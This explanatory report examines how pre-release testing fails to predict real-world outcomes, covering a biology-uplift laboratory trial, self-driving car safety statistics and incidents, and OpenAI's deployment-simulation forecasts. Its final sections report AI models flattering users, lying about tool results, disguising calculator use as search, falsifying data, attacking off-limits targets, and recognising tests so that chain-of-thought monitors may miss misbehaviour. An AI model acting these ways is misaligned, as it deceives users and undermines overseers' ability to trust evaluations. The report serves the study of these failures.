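There were signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at cell culture, a basic laboratory skill, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through the rest of the task.

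In the logs, the models gave participants usable instructions for routine procedures, but on a task that required specific materials they often recommended the wrong ones, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. This may be why the models' knowledge didn't translate into more success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture.

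### What the laboratory trial could have missed

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

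If 1,000 beginners made the same attempt, about 66 would succeed at the internet group's rate. If a model doubled the odds, about 123 would, but a trial like this one would probably report no significant difference. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On that estimate, a large increase is unlikely but a moderate one is quite possible.

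The laboratory result is harder to use as safety evidence than the medical one. The Oxford trial found no improvement in medical decisions, and a company that promises better decisions has to show one. To support a claim that its model won't help people do harm, a company needs a trial that would have detected such help. The average beginner may also be the wrong person to study, since a single capable user could do most of the damage.

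The conditions of the trial could have made the models look more or less dangerous than they are in use. Participants received a working laboratory and its supplies, which a real novice would have to obtain, and the usual safety classifiers were off. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could not work outside the sessions and had no specialized biology software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

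It is also unclear how much of the gap between the written tests and the laboratory came from the users. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and, on many of the tests, brought their scores close to or above the models' own. Unlike most of the Oxford participants, these novices could get knowledge out of a model. The difficulty in Hong's trial may therefore have come less from the conversation than from the physical work. If so, written tests may have overstated the hazard mainly because they leave out laboratory work, and a model connected to laboratory equipment could close much of the gap without any change in its users.

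### The cost of testing with people

Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected 2,520 answers from six models for their main experiment without recruiting any participants. Hong's 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, about 22,600 paid hours in total, in a laboratory that also needed staff, safety training and ethical approval. Even in the Google study, which ran inside an existing app, doctors spent more than 250 hours reviewing 517 cases. Schwartz and Waters (2026) write in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that many people regard human testing as slow and manual, and that tests built around the model treat differences between users as noise. They propose a shared center with large remote panels of participants, which would spread the cost but could not accommodate hands-on laboratory work.

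The delay is harder to avoid than the expense. Hong's participants began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.1 came out four days before the trial ended, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The Oxford results, for models from 2024, appeared in a journal that same month. The exact percentages in both trials describe models that many users had already stopped using. The findings about people may stay valid longer, since patients don't learn which symptoms to mention when a new model comes out, although a model that asks better questions could make this matter less.

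Trials can save time by giving up statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends detailed description of how people use a model over formal hypothesis tests, partly because regulators are not yet waiting for a yes-or-no answer. Hong's step-by-step records show how much such description can add, but the comparison group was also essential. The researchers had expected beginners to find cell culture difficult. Without the comparison group, in which 55% managed it using only the internet, the AI group's 69% would have looked like alarming evidence that the models helped.

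Comparison groups are also becoming harder to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the summaries in search results, on the study's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

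## Self-driving cars from pilot to fleet

Hong's laboratory trial could have missed a moderate effect because so few beginners succeeded. The problem is worse in tests of self-driving cars because deaths, the most important outcome, happen only about once in every 90 million miles of American driving. No pilot program covers enough miles to measure that rate. A large fleet eventually can, but by then the company has changed the software many times, entered new cities and put hundreds of cars on the same streets.

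### How many miles a claim needs

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to demonstrate their safety. Suppose that a car has a probability *p* of a fatal failure in any mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a developer needs a clean record so long that a car with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

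e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

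Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock show that an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would need more miles because deaths would be rarer.

The following table applies the formula to a one-million-mile pilot, using Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers. The last row includes an estimate of unreported crashes.

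| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Chance that a car with this rate has none in 1 million miles | Miles without one needed to claim a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 99% | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 46% | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 15% | 1.6 million |
| Any crash | 382 | 2% | 0.8 million |

If a self-driving car completed a million-mile pilot without a crash of any kind, that would be good evidence that it crashes less often than human drivers do. Completing the pilot without a death would provide almost no evidence about how often the car kills people, because even a car a hundred times as deadly as the average human driver would have a one-in-three chance of doing so.

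Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. The observed injury rate was twice the human rate, but with only two events the true rate could have been anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to seven times it. The cars also had trained operators ready to take over, so the results reflect the car and operator together, whereas a robotaxi drives without an operator.

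The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every mile, but any software update could change it. If only the miles since the last update count, a company that drives 10 million miles on each release can, even with no deaths, rule out only death rates above about 27 times the human one. If all the miles count, the average can hide a bad release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that the assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case, useful for exposing claims that even ideal conditions wouldn't support. The post favors asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from design work and earlier tests. This is closer to how companies develop cars, but the answer depends on how well justified that earlier confidence was.

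### Disengagement reports

Deaths were too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so people looked for a more frequent event to count. California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system gave up control or the test driver took it back. Anyone could then rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

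*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a ranking is unsound. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, describes them as records of what each permit holder did and does not offer them as a comparison between companies. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, all of which affect the result.

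Suppose two companies use identical software, which needs a human to take over (a "disengagement") once every 10,000 miles on quiet roads and once every 500 miles downtown. One company drives 90% of its test miles on quiet roads and reports a disengagement about every 3,400 miles. The other drives 90% downtown and reports one about every 550 miles. The second company looks six times worse, though it has probably learned more about the situations its cars handle poorly.

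A disengagement is also partly the test driver's decision, so a company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the testing more dangerous. The reports left a lot out, including tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. Cars in commercial deployment came under different reporting rules, so the figures could not be used to track a system from prototype into service. California has since adopted broader safety reporting, which also makes it hard to compare the old and new periods.

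### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues see the same mistake in other uses of operating data, where people treat data that others collected for monitoring or compliance as a test of which system is better. They describe five ways the data and the claim can fail to match, and propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" that addresses each one.

| Mismatch | Example from driving | What the contract requires |
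|---|---|---|
| Construct | A disengagement records a takeover, which may or may not have prevented harm | Define the capability and show that the measured event represents it |
| Exposure | Federal crash reports count crashes but not miles | State the opportunities for failure over which to calculate a rate |
| Domain | A record from one city's streets may not apply to freeways or snow | State the conditions that the claim covers |
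| Capture | Companies differ in how much they find out about a crash | Document how events enter the data and how people classify them |
| Governance | The operator holds the best data and has an interest in the result | Disclose who had access, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluators were |

The contract starts from the claim, whereas evaluators often start from whatever data they have. For example, the claim "safer than a human driver" might be made measurable as "fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers have on the same city's surface streets". Lin and colleagues want companies to specify the claim this way before deployment, because a company that didn't record mileage or road conditions may be unable to recover them later.

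The proposal is conceptual, and Lin and colleagues don't say how to put it into practice. It sets no threshold for enough evidence, so a company could complete every line honestly and still have very little evidence. Its main value is in making the company write down premise 2, the claim that the tested conditions resemble those of use, so that others can dispute it.

### Cruise's crash and withdrawal

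On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise then halted driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

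Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because it gets the car out of traffic, so tests on ordinary collisions would have supported the rule that caused the injury. Testing may never include a case where a person is trapped under the car. The recall was so large because all of Cruise's cars shared the same software and therefore the same flaw.

The dispute over what Cruise disclosed illustrates the governance problem in the evaluation contract, because the regulator depended on Cruise for the evidence it needed to judge the company. Cruise's overall record is also hard to assess from outside. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, counts 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that a person would typically have reported to the police. It gives no crash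 rate for Cruise because mileage was available only for Waymo.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's published record is now much stronger evidence than any pilot could provide. Its Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The cars had about 180 crashes in which anyone was hurt, 82% fewer than the estimated 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. About three crashes seriously injured or killed someone, compared with an expected 58.

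The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises it to account for the 32% that nobody reports to the police.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, reports that a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The fleet has since driven nearly forty times as far and entered new cities, and the reduction has barely changed.

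IIHS reached a similar conclusion in its own analysis, though it used Waymo's mileage data. It removed hundreds of duplicate federal reports and judged from the descriptions which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

The two analyses agree much less about individual cities.

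| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction according to Waymo | Reduction in police-reportable crashes according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase, from few crashes |

San Francisco has Waymo's best result in one column and nearly its worst in the other. The analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. Most of the variation in Waymo's own percentages comes from the benchmark, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The cars' injury-crash rates are fairly similar, so a reduction of 90% in one city and 71% in another doesn't mean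 the cars drive better in the first.

Critics also object that the correction for unreported crashes uses a national estimate, which may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction, the reduction would still be roughly 74%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle fell by just as much, and that its airbags work whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

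Waymo's safety advantage also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA considers it far too low a bar. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A comparison with newer cars is possible because insurers know which cars they cover. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, found that over about 25 million miles Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models. Older cars in the benchmark therefore don't fully explain Waymo's advantage.

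Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. This approach is reasonable for measuring the service's average effect but is of little use for judging any one release. If a release accounted for 2% of the miles and had ten times the usual rate of injury crashes, it would be more dangerous than the human benchmark, yet the combined figure would still show a reduction of about 79%. Waymo would probably notice about 36 injury crashes where it expected four. A release that was ten times as likely to kill someone would be much harder to detect.

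Even this record is too short for a separate comparison of deaths, as Waymo itself says. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths and a single unchanging system, and it uses a national average that includes freeways and motorcycles.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in already crowded streets.

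Just over 800 robotaxis entered the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

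Cars that cope well individually can fail together when they rely on the same remote workers. Suppose that 20 workers serve 800 cars and each request takes a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes about seven requests a minute, and the workers easily keep up. In a power cut, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The workers can answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It spends ten of those minutes driving, one being helped and 29 stopped in the road, waiting. With 200 cars, the same power cut would produce about 18 requests a minute and almost no waiting.

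A test of one car in a real power cut would therefore have gone well, and so would a pilot with 200 cars. The system had worked in smaller outages. It failed this time because every car requested help at once and there were too few staff for the number of cars. Waymo acknowledged that it had set up the confirmation requests during its early deployment and was now changing them to suit its current scale.

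Timing also affected the harm. If the 1,593 stoppages had been spread across a year, other drivers would have gone around the cars. Because they happened on one evening, the cars blocked each other as well as everyone else. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's systems treat each car as independent. The expected failure rate in the earlier formula has the same limitation because it averages over uses, so it would be identical whether the failures came one at a time or all at once.

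Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. It was also foreseeable, since Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and cars obstructing the road.

Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars cross dark intersections without asking a person to confirm. This removes the bottleneck, but Waymo had added the check out of caution and now needs evidence that the cars are safe without it. The 7,000 crossings may provide some, if Waymo separates those a person confirmed from those the cars made alone. The change also depends on Waymo being able to reach the cars. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco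 Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake, which might cut communications as well as power.

Almost none of this appears in the crash statistics. They include a stopped robotaxi only if there is a collision, so they omit harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed. At the city's March 2026 hearing on the power cut, Waymo began by citing an 88% reduction in serious crashes in San Francisco. Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't measure how long Waymo's cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote operator. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to give the supervisors either number.

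### Freeways, school buses and the 2026 recalls

Freeways are another gap in the crash record. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study includes them, although the Inquirer reports that they account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

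Freeway driving exposed a fault that years of city driving had not resolved. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*; CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). California's DMV then banned Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide.

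Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Both covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo had not finished a remedy for the closed lanes when it announced the recall, and it said the problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries. A crash rate therefore couldn't have revealed the danger to road workers, even if it had included freeways.

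Regulators are also examining whether an earlier fix worked. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing. On November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into that recall. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had finished installing the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

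The fix didn't eliminate the problem, and the incident count alone isn't enough to tell whether it helped. The fleet grew quickly, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry, so the cars probably met many more school buses after the fix than before it. To judge the new software, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period and how many they drove past.

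## Forecasting how a language model will behave after release

A company that runs a chatbot can replace the model for all its users within a day or two, so a fault its tests missed may reach millions of people before anyone notices. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company has since developed a way to forecast a new model's behavior by having it reply to real conversations from the previous model's users. These forecasts were better than OpenAI's older tests at predicting which kinds of misbehavior would become more common. But one was wrong by a factor of 21, and overall they did no better than assuming nothing would change.

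### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

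OpenAI had checked the update in four ways.

| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and chat behavior | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Nothing that blocked this one | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like it | It measured approval and usage |
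| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that tells people what they want to hear tends to do well on all of them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. A trial that uses the same ratings can show whether the training raised them, but not whether they reward the wrong behavior. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

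The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the new ratings signal, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Engineers reported the same integration problem with readiness scores.

OpenAI also found that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and the company's safety work had not prioritized this use.

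OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers. Their unease deserved less weight if they had often felt the same about harmless updates. The company added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when the user trial looked good. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but not a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

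### The evaluation gap

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They explain that the gap exists because many tests fail to measure the ability they are meant to, real users behave in ways that the tests leave out, and nobody can anticipate every way a general-purpose system might fail.

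In one of their examples, which is close to the GPT-4o case, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The models' scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

To measure the gap, a developer needs a prediction in the same units as the eventual outcome, and most test scores don't provide one. If a model gives unsafe replies to 4% of a set of difficult prompts, the developer can't calculate from that figure how many unsafe replies to expect in 100,000 ordinary conversations, because nobody knows how often such prompts occur.

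### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI announced its forecasting method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
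2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for the graders, which are themselves language models, and have them count each kind of misbehavior in the simulated replies. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

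In the failure-rate formula, the sampled conversations supply the mix of inputs, *p*ᵢ, and the new model's replies supply the failure rates, *f*ᵢ. Nobody has to divide the inputs into types or guess how common each type is. The method still assumes that people will use the new model roughly as they used the old one.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. They made three sets of forecasts, the first two in retrospect, each predicting one model's behavior from its predecessor's conversations.

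The study compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covered nine of the content categories. The other used the previous model's rates as its forecasts.

### Predicting the direction of change

For content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

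The two methods disagreed on only five of the 13, and three of those concerned extremist content. Challenging Prompts had recorded no failures in that category for any of the models, so it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The simulation got all three right, but by narrow margins. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of one conversation in a sample of 200,000, which is roughly the number taken from GPT-5.2. Without the extremism category, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10.

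A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. The simulation still did better, and it didn't need a separate set of prompts for each kind of misbehavior, but its lead was much smaller than in the headline figures.

### Predicting the rates

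Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 the same as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

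The following table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
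| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful, since it correctly warned of a threefold increase. The forecasts in the last three rows would have given false reassurance. Emotional reliance, the category closest to the GPT-4o failure, was forecast to become slightly less common but more than doubled.

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search, occurred about 20 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

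Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change. The results did not support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count, and the simulation did better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The forecast for fabricating facts worsened the simulation's average the most, and without that category the simulation would have done slightly better overall. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat.

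The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047). Challenging Prompts was a fairly easy baseline to beat, because the researchers converted its test scores into rates by fitting a line through only three earlier models for each category, and OpenAI itself warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary use.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The published results use the second set, with some errors in the comparison figures corrected later. OpenAI could have used only the first set in deciding whether to release the model, and that set did not significantly beat either alternative.

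### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the new model's users have different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce how the model runs in ChatGPT. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations from its own users. Call the original forecast *F*, the rate from this second simulation *E* and the actual rate *A*. Then

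*F* / *A* = (*F* / *E*) × (*E* / *A*)

The first ratio on the right compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations, so it isolates the effect of the old conversations. The second compares a simulation with reality for the same model and period, so it isolates the effect of the simulated environment.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the old conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. For calculator hacking, *F* / *A* is about 1/21, so the simulated environment must have understated the rate at least eightfold. The two kinds of error can also cancel. If the simulated environment halved a rate and the old conversations doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right, but the errors might not cancel in the next forecast.

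Williams and colleagues find this encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. They suspect the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. Only another set of forecasts for a new chat model can show how much the fix helps.

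The small effect of old conversations may not last either. The four models were close relatives, released within about seven months, and people probably used them in similar ways. The researchers warn against applying the result to a model that can do something its predecessors couldn't. The median change in rates was also larger during a single model's time in service than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during those periods. A forecast that is accurate two weeks after release could be out of date a few months later.

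The simulation also covers only one reply, which the new model adds to a conversation that an older model helped to write. If a new model gradually makes a user more dependent or more suspicious, the old conversations won't contain the results. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. The method might have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, since its audit looks for problems not listed in advance, but it would have been less likely to catch effects that build up over weeks of use.

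### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Earlier engineers seldom faced this problem, because a radiator in a vacuum chamber works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) mentions Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of gaming a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to detect a test, whereas a language model may learn to detect one without anyone intending it.

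Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones and traditional tests, all with GPT-5.2 writing the replies. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. For the other two, monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. One monitor looked for explicit statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for "metagaming", or any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

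| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

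Researchers write on OpenAI's alignment research blog that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, though recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Training can make models more aware that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% later.

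Results from a newer model suggest that simulated conversations may not stay convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may reflect how readily Astra identifies any task as a test. However, rates of metagaming were almost identical in real and simulated traffic, which supports the method.

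Some of the triggers also occur in ordinary use. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives two examples, a tool that returns an error and a file that someone has edited since the model last looked at it.

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

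In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked off-limits targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the tests exaggerate the danger. However, the institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

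Researchers mostly detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable. The news site Transformer points out that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so the true rate of evaluation awareness may be higher than the measured rate.

### Simulating tools

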